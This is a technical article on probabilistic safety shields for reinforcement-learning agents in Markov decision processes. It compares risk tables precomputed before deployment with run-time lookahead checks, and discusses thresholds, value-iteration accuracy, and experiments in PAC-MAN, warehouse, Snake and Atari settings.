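# Precomputed Safety Shields and Online Lookahead Checks for Markov Decision Processes

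## What a safety shield computes, and when

A safety shield sits between an autonomous agent and its environment and blocks or replaces any action that, according to a model of the environment, is too likely to lead to harm. Most research on shields concerns reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward and must try actions before it has data on their effects. Shields began in the verification of reactive systems, which are programs that run indefinitely and respond to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied them to learning agents, with shields that ruled out harm entirely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) allowed a small probability of harm, and calculated the risk of each action before the agent ran and stored it in a table.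 *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) moved this calculation to run time, between one decision and the next.

### The model and the property

A probabilistic shield is based on a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states, a set of available actions in each state, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include whatever matters about the past. The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone on a grid, where each cell is a state. In one cell next to a building, the action "north" moves the drone one cell north with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind pushes it diagonally into the wall.

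A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the full history and may choose at random, but the simplest kind assigns one fixed action to each state. Once a policy is chosen, the probability of ever reaching a given set of states is determined. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, note that policies with one fixed action per state can attain both the lowest and the highest such probability. The safest action in a state therefore does not depend on how the agent got there, so each state can be given a single, fixed risk.

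A safety property requires that something bad never happens. In the definition that Alshiekh and colleagues use, every run that violates the property has a finite beginning after which no continuation can undo the violation. For example, "the drone never hits a building" is a safety property, but "the drone eventually delivers its package" is not, because the delivery could still happen after any finite time. Some safety properties refer to the past, such as a rule that a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds. Adding a timer to the state lets us mark the states in which the valve closes early as bad states. The same method works for safety properties in general, so a shield always has to determine how likely the process is to reach a bad state.

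### Where the shield sits

In pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions and the agent picks one. In post-shielding, the agent proposes an action and the shield either passes it on or substitutes a permitted one. Pre-shielding is easy to add to learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. Post-shielding requires nothing of the agent and works even on one that has finished training. An agent that is still learning, though, may credit a reward to the action it proposed when the shield's substitute earned it. In their survey, Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action that the shield carried out.

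In either position, the shield should stay on after training. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. In most of their experiments, agents trained with a shield learned policies that were less safe than those learned without one. An agent that never experiences a collision has little chance to learn to avoid them, and penalising blocked actions did not solve the problem.

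### Minimal risk and action risk

To judge an action, a shield needs the probability that harm follows from it. That probability depends on what the agent does afterwards, which the shield cannot foresee. The usual way out is to assume the best. The minimal risk V(s) is the probability of ever reaching a bad state from s if every later choice is the safest one. The action risk Q(s, a) is the probability of ever reaching a bad state if the agent takes a in s and every later choice is the safest one. In a bad state V(s) = 1. In every other state

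Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

V(s) = min over a of Q(s, a) = min over a of Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

The risk of an action is the average of the minimal risks of the states it may lead to, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. A state's minimal risk is the risk of its safest action.

The recursion does not always determine V uniquely. If a run ends in a harmless state that the process never leaves, the equation for that state is V(end) = V(end), which any number satisfies. Chatterjee and colleagues call the unwanted solutions spurious fixed points. The true minimal risk is the smallest solution with values between 0 and 1, which gives V(end) = 0.

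Q(s, a) is a best-case figure because it assumes that every later choice is the safest one available. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices after a permitted action can still cause harm with high probability. The maximal risk is the probability of harm if every choice is the most dangerous one available. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives its recursion, which has a maximum in place of the minimum and again takes the smallest solution as the right one. A shield based on maximal risk would not depend on the agent choosing well later, but it might block so many actions that the agent could not do its job.

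### A three-state example

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain of three states small enough to solve by hand, described here with simpler labels. In state 1, the agent chooses between "risky", which causes harm with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to state 2, and "careful", which always leads to state 2. State 2 offers the same two actions, except that they lead to state 3. State 3 has a single action, which causes harm with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends the run safely.

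The calculation starts at the end of the chain. State 3 offers no choice of action, so V(3) = 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.1. In state 2, careful leads straight to state 3 and has risk 0.1, while risky has risk 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19, so the minimal risk is V(2) = 0.1. The calculation for state 1 is the same, with V(2) in place of V(3), so the minimal risks are (0.1, 0.1, 0.1).

For the maximal risks the agent always takes the risky action. State 3 again has 0.1. State 2 has 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19, and state 1 has 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.19 = 0.271. (A direct check: the agent survives three separate dangers with probability 0.9³ = 0.729.)

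| State | Q(s, careful) | Q(s, risky) | Minimal risk V(s) | Maximal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.271 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 3 | single action: 0.1 | single action: 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In state 1, the action risk of *risky* (0.19) is lower than the maximal risk (0.271) because the action risk is calculated on the assumption that the agent will be careful in state 2.

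### The classical shield and the need for a threshold

The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues built ignores probabilities. It treats the environment as the opponent in a two-player game, able to pick any outcome the model allows, however improbable. The algorithm starts with the set of bad states and repeatedly adds every state in which every available action could lead into the set, until there are no more to add. The remaining states form the "winning region", from which the agent can avoid the bad states forever. The shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the agent inside this region.

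One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, between one and two litres flow in each second. The outflow may be zero, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, since six more litres could flow in before the valve may close again. It therefore acts well before an overflow, at the last point where avoiding one is still certain. If the model covers everything the environment can do, no violation occurs. The shield also interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if the environment could afterwards force a violation.

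This method finds no winning region among the chain's three states. The only action in state 3 can cause harm, so the method adds state 3 to the dangerous set, then states 2 and 1. Heck and colleagues extend the classical shield to such cases by permitting only the actions with minimal risk in each state. Their version allows careful, blocks risky, and accepts the 0.1 risk in state 3, which no policy can avoid. It permits no avoidable risk, however small, so it would block risky even if that action caused harm only once in a billion attempts.

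How much this strictness limits the agent depends heavily on the agent and the environment. Heck and colleagues measured the share of an agent's choices that different shields permitted. In a small grid with slippery cells and a pit, the classical shield permitted 2 percent of the choices of an agent built to maximise reward without regard to safety. In the largest of their drone-delivery models, it permitted 98.7 percent of the choices of an agent trained to be cautious.

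When actions have random outcomes, a shield therefore usually needs a threshold, the highest risk at which it still allows an action. The threshold may limit an action's risk directly or relative to the lowest risk possible in the same state. In a demonstration from the survey by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone has to cross a grid where wind displaces it with probability 0.05. With a threshold of zero, the drone learned to go all the way around a building. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it learned to fly between the buildings at a slightly greater distance from the walls, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with a zero threshold or no shield. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions during training. The faster learning may not carry over beyond this one grid world, but the tradeoff between risk and freedom of action is general.

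### Before deployment or at run time

Shields of this kind usually count only harm within the next k steps. If every step carries some fixed chance of harm, then harm is certain over an unlimited future, and a shield can't use risk to distinguish between actions. The survey suggests setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected life of the battery or the time that a safety procedure takes. Jansen and colleagues also limit the horizon because errors in a learned model accumulate over longer horizons.

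The k-step risks V_k and Q_k follow the same recursion with a countdown. V_0 is 1 in bad states and 0 everywhere else. After that

Q_k(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′)

and V_k(s) is the smallest Q_k(s, a) among the available actions, or 1 if s is a bad state. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define risk in this way, with the action under examination as the first of the k steps.

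A stored shield looks up action risks that were computed before deployment. A lookahead check computes them during the run by building the part of the model that the agent can reach within k steps and evaluating the recursion there. If both use the same model, horizon and starting information, they return the same number, barring rounding errors and software bugs. Leaving out the rest of the model doesn't change the result, because V_k(s) depends only on states that the process can reach from s within k steps. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) explains that a step-bounded value takes a finite number of rounds of the recursion, so both methods can complete the calculation without cutting it off early.

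In practice the two often differ because one of the three conditions fails. The simplest case is a difference in horizon. In state 1 of the chain, a check with k = 2 computes a risk of 0 for the careful action and 0.1 for the risky one, while a table with k = 3 lists 0.1 and 0.19. The shorter calculation stops before it reaches the unavoidable danger in state 3. The models differ when conditions change after deployment and only the run-time check receives the new probabilities.

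A lookahead check and a precomputed table can also start from different information. The lookahead check of Könighofer and colleagues begins while the agent is on its way to the next decision, before other agents have moved, and averages over their possible moves. Suppose a warehouse robot is approaching a crossing and a second robot is about to turn left or right with equal probability. Driving straight on has a risk of 0.2 if the second robot turns left and 0 if it turns right. A check that starts before the turn returns 0.1, while a table consulted at the crossing returns 0.2 or 0. All three figures are correct for what was known at the time, but with a threshold of 0.15, the early check would permit the robot to drive straight on, and the table would block it if the second robot turns left.

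A stored shield and a lookahead check use the same underlying number, so the choice between them depends on other considerations. The first is how much storage, preparation and decision time each requires. The second is how far the model can be trusted, since its errors affect both the table and the lookahead. The third is the resulting run bound, which is an upper limit on the probability that harm occurs at any time in a whole run, whatever the agent proposes. Limiting the risk of each action does not by itself establish this bound. In the three-state chain, each risky action has an action risk of 0.19, but an agent that takes both faces a risk of 0.271.

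## Computing a shield before deployment

The stored shields that current tools produce go back to a procedure that Jansen and colleagues released in 2018 and described again in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020). The procedure is designed for one controlled agent that moves through a network of positions along with several other agents. The paper calls these other agents adversaries, even if they are not hostile, such as forklifts doing routine work.

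### From observed behaviour to a table of risks

The first step is to learn how the adversaries move. Jansen and colleagues observed each adversary in small arenas and counted how often it moved in each direction from each position. They recorded the controlled agent's position only as a zone relative to the adversary, such as "near and to the north". If a ghost in a maze went north in 60 of the 80 cases where it stood at a certain junction and the player was near and to the north, the model gives that move a probability of 0.75. Using zones reduces the number of observations needed and allows the same behaviour model to be used in larger arenas. However, it assumes that an adversary behaves the same way wherever the agent is within a zone. Any error in the estimated probabilities carries over into the risks calculated from them.

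The next step combines the behaviour models with the map of the arena into a safety-relevant model, a reduced MDP that keeps only what affects the safety property. Its states record the position of every agent and whose turn it is. They leave out the status of the rewards, such as which dots the player has eaten or which packages are still on the shelves. This makes the model much smaller, because each item that may be present or gone doubles the number of states. Leaving the items out is harmless as long as they don't influence the danger. If the ghosts guarded the remaining dots, for example, the model would have to include the dots. Rieder and colleagues still use such a reduced model in 2026 to make shields feasible for larger problems.

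The designer then fixes a horizon and runs a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates how likely a model is to satisfy a given property. Jansen and colleagues used Storm, which computes the action risk for every action available in each state where it is the agent's turn. The agent's own moves always succeed in this model, so the risk of a move is the minimal risk of the state it leads to. The results go into a lookup table, and at run time the shield compares them with a threshold.

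Because the table stores risks rather than decisions about which actions to allow, an operator can change the threshold during a run without any new model checking. Jansen and colleagues loosened the threshold slightly when the agent stopped making progress on its task, then restored it once progress resumed.

### Relative and absolute thresholds

The threshold of Jansen and colleagues is relative. It allows action a in state s if

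δ · Q(s, a) ≤ V(s)

where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and with δ = 0 every action does. In state 1 of the three-state chain, the shield allows the risky action only if δ is at most 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53.

This rule always leaves the agent at least one action. The safest action has Q(s, a) = V(s), and multiplying a risk by a number no greater than 1 cannot increase it, so the safest action always passes. The safest policy therefore remains available in every state, so the shield does not change any state's minimal risk.

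An absolute threshold allows an action if Q(s, a) ≤ λ, so some states may have no allowed action. In the chain with λ = 0.05, for example, both actions in state 1 are too risky. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, call such states dangerous, and their shield then permits only the actions with the lowest risk. In state 1 that is the careful action, whose risk of 0.1 is still twice the threshold. When their shield corrects actions after the agent has chosen, the user supplies the replacement rule. This rule may be as simple as "always brake", which is a poor fallback where stopping is dangerous.

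A relative threshold can also apply to the probability of staying safe. *TEMPEST*, a tool for computing shields (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021), blocks an action if its safety probability is less than a chosen fraction of the highest available. This rule behaves very differently from that of Jansen and colleagues, although the two sound similar. The table applies three rules to the riskier of two actions, first in a state where both actions are fairly safe and then in one where both are dangerous.

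| Rule | Risks 0.001 and 0.01 | Risks 0.4 and 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute, λ = 0.05 | allows the riskier action | blocks it; the safer one is the fallback |
| Relative to minimal risk, δ = 0.9 | blocks it (0.009 > 0.001) | allows it (0.396 ≤ 0.4) |
| Relative to best safety probability, 0.9 | allows it (0.99 ≥ 0.899) | allows it (0.56 ≥ 0.54) |

The δ rule blocks an action that adds 0.009 to the risk and allows one that adds 0.04. It is strictest where the agent is safest, and in a state with V(s) = 0 it blocks every action with any risk, unless δ is 0. The rule does adapt to situations where every option is dangerous, as Jansen and colleagues intended. But a relative threshold of 0.9 is hard to interpret without knowing which probability it multiplies.

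### Shortcuts for large models

Even the safety-relevant model is often too large for a single calculation, so Jansen and colleagues compute the table state by state. For each decision, they build only the part of the model that the process can reach within the horizon. This needs far less memory and lets several processors work in parallel. The result is still exact because the k-step risks depend only on that part and the shield does not alter them. However, some work is repeated because the regions around neighbouring states overlap.

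A second shortcut ignores adversaries that are too far away to reach the agent within the horizon. If every agent moves at most one position per round and the horizon is ten rounds, an adversary more than 20 positions away cannot collide with the agent. This shortcut is also exact, provided that the model uses the correct top speed for adversaries and that distant adversaries do not affect how nearby ones behave. The second condition holds because, in the behaviour models, an adversary's moves depend only on its own position and the agent's zone.

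The designer can also shield only a few critical states, such as the crossings near a busy exit, and let the agent act freely in all others. This requires knowing which states are dangerous. It also makes the stored numbers less meaningful, because they are computed as if the agent makes the safest choice at every later step, including steps where no shield enforces it.

### One adversary at a time

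The number of states grows exponentially with the number of adversaries, so treating adversaries separately saves the most computation. Jansen and colleagues calculate the risk of a collision with each adversary as if it were alone, then combine the results with the inclusion-exclusion principle. For two adversaries with separate risks p and q, the combined risk is p + q − pq. They justify this by saying that crashes with different adversaries are statistically independent.

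Even when adversaries are independent, combining their separate risk figures can underestimate the true risk, because each figure is a minimum over the agent's later choices, and the best choices against one adversary may be the worst against another. Suppose a warehouse robot can enter an aisle that ends in a T-junction, where it has to turn left or right. Forklift A may then drive into the left branch and forklift B into the right one, each with probability 0.5, and either would hit a robot that had turned that way. The risk of entering the aisle is 0 with only A in the model, because the robot can turn right, and also 0 with only B, because it can turn left. The combined figure is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, but the true minimal risk is 0.5 because the robot can't turn both ways.

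A relative threshold can make this worse. Suppose the robot could also wait outside the aisle, where A hits it with probability 0.05 whatever it does later. The table lists a risk of 0 for entering and 0.05 for waiting. The minimal risk in this state therefore appears to be 0, so the δ rule blocks waiting and forces the robot into the aisle.

If the collisions are independent under every policy, the combined figure is never higher than the true minimal risk, because any one policy has at least the minimal risk against each adversary. The figure is correct only if a single policy is the safest against all adversaries at once. Independence is doubtful, though, for an agent that reacts to what it sees. A robot that swerves to avoid A may end up in the path of B, which makes the two collisions dependent.

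A safe alternative still handles one adversary at a time. The designer fixes a single route for the agent, calculates the probability of a collision with each adversary along that route, and adds the probabilities. The sum is never lower than the true minimal risk, whether or not the adversaries move independently. In the example, turning left gives 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, which is the true minimum. In general the sum will be too high, because an agent on a fixed route cannot react to the adversaries, and a shield based on it will block more than it has to. Jansen and colleagues do not compare their combined figures with a calculation that includes all adversaries, so the size of the error in their experiments is unknown.

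### The PAC-MAN and warehouse experiments

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. The player gains 10 points for each dot and loses 1 for each step. It gains 500 for clearing the maze and loses 500 if a ghost catches it, and either event ends the episode. The player was a simple learning agent whose only inputs were the distance to the nearest dot and whether a ghost was close. In one maze, the full model has about 10^50 states and the safety-relevant model about 10^12. Storm analyzed the safety-relevant model in many separate calculations, each on a model of roughly a million states with a horizon of ten steps. The scores and win rates cover 300 training episodes.

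| Maze size | Ghosts | Model-checking calls | Seconds | Score without shield | Score with shield | Win rate without | Win rate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 584 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 1,072 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 3,681 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 19,941 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

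The shield raised the score in every maze, and Jansen and colleagues conclude that it makes learning much faster. The results are weaker evidence of safety. An episode ends only in victory or capture, so a win rate of 0.84 means that the ghost still caught the shielded player in 16 percent of episodes. In the maze with four ghosts, the shield delayed capture but almost never prevented it. The average score of 339.9 in that maze shows that the player survived longer, because it must have eaten more than 80 dots per episode to reach that score despite the penalty for capture.

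Jansen and colleagues attribute the failures with three and four ghosts to the horizon, since a player that looks ten steps ahead notices too late that the ghosts are surrounding it. Treating the ghosts separately may also have contributed, because this misses cases where the player could escape from any one ghost but not from all of them together. The results are consistent with both explanations. The experiment also used the adjustable threshold, so its results do not correspond to any single value of δ.

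In the second experiment, a forklift had to collect packages in a warehouse and bring them to an exit that other forklifts also used. Jansen and colleagues shielded only the crossings closest to the exit. Without a shield, the forklift delivered all packages in 16 percent of episodes, with an average score of −186. With two, four and eight shielded crossings, the rate rose to 31, 59 and 71 percent, and the average score to −27.6, 303 and 420, respectively. Shielding more crossings made little further difference. This supports the idea that a small table covering the right places can provide most of the benefit, although 29 percent of episodes with eight shielded crossings still ended in a collision.

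### Safe upper values for longer horizons

A longer horizon might have warned the player earlier, and some properties have no natural time limit. Without a limit, the calculation needs more care. The standard algorithm, value iteration, starts with a risk of 1 in bad states and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly applies the recursion for V. Quatmann and Katoen (2018) point out in *Sound Value Iteration* that round k yields exactly the probability of reaching the target within k steps. Each further round therefore accounts for harm that takes one more step to happen, so the values approach the true risk from below but in general never reach it.

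Many tools stop once a round changes the values by less than a small threshold, typically 10⁻⁶, but the values can still be far from correct at that point. Suppose a state has a single action that causes harm with probability 10⁻⁷, ends the run safely with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise changes nothing. The run is equally likely to end in harm or safely, so the true risk is 0.5. The first round raises the estimate from 0 to only 10⁻⁷, which is a change below the threshold, so the algorithm stops with that estimate.

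Established tools make errors of this kind. In *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) tested a model in which a process moves along a chain of 20 states but often returns to the start. The true minimal probability of reaching the target is 1/3, but ordinary value iteration returned 0.247 in both of the model checkers Storm and mcsta. If the target were a bad state, a shield with λ = 0.3 would have allowed an action whose true risk was 1/3. Linear programming and policy iteration are exact in theory, but with ordinary floating-point arithmetic they also gave wrong answers once the chain was long enough.

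Interval iteration solves the problem by running a second calculation from above. This calculation starts with a risk of 1 in every state whose value is still unknown and applies the same recursion. The true risk always lies between the two results, and the algorithm stops when they are close together. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, explain that computing minimal probabilities first requires finding the states from which the agent can avoid the target with certainty. The algorithm sets the risk of these states to 0. Without this step, the calculation from above could settle on a spurious fixed point. Interval iteration can be slow. In an example from Quatmann and Katoen with a true probability of 0.75, it needed about 300,000 rounds to get the answer right, while ordinary value iteration stopped at 0.7248.

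Sound value iteration, the method that Quatmann and Katoen propose, usually needs fewer rounds. Consider first a model with one action per state. For each state s that is neither bad nor certain to be safe, let p(s) be the probability of harm within k steps and r(s) the probability that the outcome is still open after k steps. Let U be the highest true risk among these states. From the state that has this risk, harm either happens within k steps or the run continues with a risk of at most U, so U ≤ p + rU and hence U ≤ p/(1 − r). The algorithm does not know which state this is, so it takes the largest such ratio over all of them, which gives

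V(s) ≤ p(s) + r(s) · max over t of p(t)/(1 − r(t))

The smallest ratio gives a lower bound in the same way. For the state with the two tiny probabilities, one round gives p = 10⁻⁷ and r = 1 − 2 · 10⁻⁷. The ratio is 0.5, so both bounds equal 0.5 and the calculation is finished. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) has a similar example, where interval iteration takes 682 rounds and sound value iteration takes one. Typical gains are smaller. Quatmann and Katoen, who extend the method to models with a choice of actions, measured an average speed-up of about 20 percent on practical benchmarks.

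Hartmanns and Kaminski's optimistic value iteration computes an upper bound differently. It runs ordinary value iteration, guesses slightly higher values and applies the recursion to the guess. If no value goes up, the guess is a proven upper bound. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require this type of bound for their shield because ordinary value iteration underestimates the risk.

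Interval iteration normally reports the midpoint between its lower and upper bounds, which may be slightly below the true risk. A shield with an absolute threshold should store the upper bound instead. The relative rule needs the upper bound for Q(s, a) and the lower bound for V(s). Because these bounds can differ, even the safest action can fail the test when δ is close to 1, so the relative rule then needs a fallback action after all.

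Rounding and programming errors remain. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025), Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues note that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration contained an omission that showed up in only one of 78 benchmark models. They wrote a version of interval iteration that rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and used a proof assistant to prove the code correct. The verified code ran about as fast as existing tools.

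### Later tools and shields

The experiments of Jansen and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest, but TEMPEST, a tool built on Storm, still uses their procedure. It computes shields from a model and a property, and can also treat other agents as opponents who choose their moves to cause harm. Pranger and colleagues tested it on warehouse models with 5,184 to 186,624 states and a horizon of 14 steps. Users still had to read its lookup table into their learning software by hand.

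Pranger and Könighofer removed that step with TEMPESTPY, a Python library. It calculates the action risks once before training, stores them, and applies an absolute threshold that the user sets afterwards. It uses sound algorithms by default. The user has to supply the safety-relevant model and a function that translates what the agent observes into a state of that model. A mistake in this function would make the shield look up the risk of the wrong state, even if the stored risks are accurate. The library generates the model automatically for a collection of small grid worlds.

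Other work extends stored shields to new settings. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) computes shields for systems that combine discrete events with continuous quantities, and stores them compactly as decision trees. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents that learn from recorded data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers shields whose model is learned. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues object that the original shield gives no formal guarantee for the agent's policy as a whole. Their shield and that of Heck and colleagues are designed to provide one.

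## Checking actions at run time by looking ahead

A stored shield must contain a risk for every state in which the agent might have to choose, including the many it will never reach. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* describes a way to analyse only the next decision. The method relies on the time between decisions, since many agents do not decide at every step. For example, a service robot that has entered a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the other end, so a computer can use the travel time to calculate the risk of each turn the robot could take there.

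### From one decision to the next

Könighofer and colleagues use the same setting as Jansen and colleagues, with one controlled agent and several adversaries on a network of positions. Agents choose where to go only at certain positions, such as crossings in a warehouse, and an action is a complete route from one crossing to the next. For each adversary, a behaviour model gives the probability of every route it might take from a crossing.

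The calculation begins as soon as the agent leaves a crossing. Suppose the next crossing is four moves away and the designer has chosen a horizon of ten rounds. Starting from the current positions of all agents, the program first adds to its model every state that the adversaries' moves could lead to before the agent reaches the crossing. It then adds every state that could follow in the ten rounds after the agent's decision, for each route the agent could choose. Each state records the agents' positions, the unfinished part of their routes, whose turn it is and how many rounds have passed since the start. Because the process can never return to an earlier state, the program can compute the risks in a single backward pass through the model.

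The backward pass applies the recursion for k-step risks, averaging over the adversaries' choices of route and taking the lowest risk where the agent chooses. At the next crossing, however, the program fixes each action in turn and calculates the resulting risk at the starting state. When the agent arrives, the shield compares these risks with a threshold and blocks the actions that fail. Könighofer and colleagues generally use the δ rule, but they also describe an absolute threshold with the safest action as the fallback. The absolute version remains in use in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which defines its shield by a k-step risk and a fixed limit.

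The calculated risks include harm on the way to the crossing, which the decision there cannot influence. This makes the δ rule more lenient. Suppose the agent has a 0.1 chance of a collision in the corridor, and two actions at the crossing have risks of 0.01 and 0.02 if it arrives safely. Calculated from the start of the corridor, their risks are 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.01 = 0.109 and 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.02 = 0.118. With δ = 0.9, the rule allows the riskier action because 0.9 · 0.118 = 0.106 is less than 0.109. If the risks were calculated at the crossing, the rule would block that action because 0.9 · 0.02 = 0.018 is more than 0.01.

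### Repeating the check after observed moves

The first calculation gives one figure per action, averaged over the positions the adversaries could be in when the agent arrives. An action that passes on average can still be too dangerous in the state the agent actually reaches, as in the earlier example of two robots at a crossing.

With a relative threshold, using the average risk can even lead the shield to block the only safe action. Suppose a robot approaches a fork, and a forklift will enter the left branch with probability 0.4 and the right branch with probability 0.6. If both vehicles enter the same branch, they collide with probability 0.5. The average risk is 0.2 for going left and 0.3 for going right, so a shield with δ = 0.9 blocks the right branch, because 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 is greater than 0.2. If the forklift then turns left, the shield only lets the robot go left too, at a risk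 of 0.5, even though the right branch is free.

Könighofer and colleagues therefore recalculate the risks when an adversary chooses a new route, if enough time remains before the agent's next decision. The shield is unsafe without this recalculation in cases like the fork, although they present it as an optimisation.

Repeating the check after an observed move takes little computation, because the backward pass has already computed the risks for the state that follows and the program only has to look them up. An action with a risk of 0 needs no new check, because no move by an adversary can make it dangerous within the horizon. If the shield last looks up the risks in the state where the agent makes its decision, it gets the same values as a table with the same model and horizon.

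### Computing times and results in Snake

Könighofer and colleagues tested the method on a two-player version of Snake. Each player steers a snake through a maze and wins by being the first to eat all the apples of its own colour or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. The shield used the model checker Storm to calculate the probability that the agent's snake would hit the other snake or its own body. At each crossing, the shield allowed only the corridors with the lowest risk.

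To see how far ahead the shield could look, they timed 200 calculations for each setting, with horizons from 10 to 29 and snakes of length 10 and 15. Computing time grew exponentially with the horizon. Up to a horizon of 17, every calculation took less than a second. At 20, the average was still under a second, but the slowest calculation took about three. Close to 30, the average exceeded ten seconds and the slowest calculations took minutes.

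The length of the snakes made little difference, even though the number of possible game positions grows exponentially with it. Most of those positions can't be reached within the horizon, so the program never builds them. Extra adversaries would require much more computation. Könighofer and colleagues estimate that each one multiplies the maximum number of states by lⁿ, where l is the snake's length and n is the number of crossings it can reach within the horizon. For a snake of length 10 and three crossings, the factor is 1,000. The timings come from games with a single adversary, so we can't tell from them how the method performs in a crowded environment.

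The first learning experiment used a shield with a horizon of 15 and a simple agent whose only input was the distance to the next apple. The shielded agent never lost a game by colliding during training. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still active. An agent trained without a shield won 54. Most of this difference must come from the shield itself, because an agent that only receives the distance to an apple cannot learn to avoid another snake.

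A later experiment used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. The agent received the map and the positions of the snakes and apples, and its rewards encouraged it to get close to the other snake and cut it off. Könighofer and colleagues trained four versions, two of which received a penalty of 100 points for every action the shield blocked. Each version then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

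| Shield during training | Wins without shield in use | Wins with shield in use (λ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| λ = 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| λ = 0.01, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| λ = 0.5, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield in use, no agent lost through a collision. They lost only when the other snake finished its apples first. The differences in the last column are small enough that they could be due to chance. Without the shield, all three agents that had trained with one did worse than the agent that had trained without one, so a shield should stay on after training. Penalties closed less than half of the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suspect this is because agents are penalized for actions that might lead to a crash some moves later, which makes the actual danger harder to learn.

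### When there is time to look ahead

The method has no upper limit on computing time, so the agent may reach a crossing before the calculation is finished. Könighofer and colleagues therefore consider it suitable only where the agent can do something else in the meantime, such as wait. That alternative must also be safe. A robot that stops in a busy aisle may be in more danger than one that keeps moving, and a shield that is still calculating cannot compare the two.

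They also recommend that the average time between decisions be longer than the average computing time. This requirement is weak because some calculations can take much longer than the average. In the Snake experiments, an agent making one decision per second would have met it at a horizon of 20, yet would sometimes have had to wait about two seconds. A designer who needs a response by a fixed deadline should plan for the slowest calculation, and 200 measurements can't establish how slow that could be.

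Decision points also have to be far enough apart. If the agent had to decide in every state, it would have almost no time for the calculation, and the number of possible futures would grow very quickly. The horizon should be longer than the distance between any two neighbouring decision points, so that the calculation covers at least one full route after the decision. The check still leaves out dangers beyond the horizon.

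### Looking ahead with an emulator

The Snake shield needs a model with explicit probabilities. Many systems have no such model but do have a simulator that can run the system forward from its current state. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) built a shield for such systems in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*. They used an emulator, a program that reproduces the Atari 2600 game console, and treated the games as black boxes.

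Before each move, the shield tries out sequences of H actions in the emulator. It allows an action if at least one sequence that starts with it avoids every unsafe state. It then carries out the allowed action that the agent rates highest. If no safe sequence exists, the shield carries out the agent's original choice, since every action leads to an unsafe state within H steps.

This check involves no probabilities because the games are deterministic once they start. Each sequence of actions has one outcome, so every k-step risk is 0 or 1. In an environment with random outcomes, the same test would be unsafe, because a single harmless sequence would show only that the agent could avoid harm by chance. Giacobbe and colleagues varied only the start of each game, by leaving the controls untouched for different lengths of time. They did not use another common test condition, in which the emulator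 randomly repeats the agent's previous action.

An Atari game can have 18 actions, so a horizon of five steps gives up to 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, sequences. To avoid checking most of them, the shield first simulates the agent's own choices. It searches for alternatives only if those choices lead to an unsafe state, and it keeps a record of unsafe sequences from one step to the next. This adds little computation as long as the agent behaves safely, but in difficult situations the computation still grows exponentially with the horizon.

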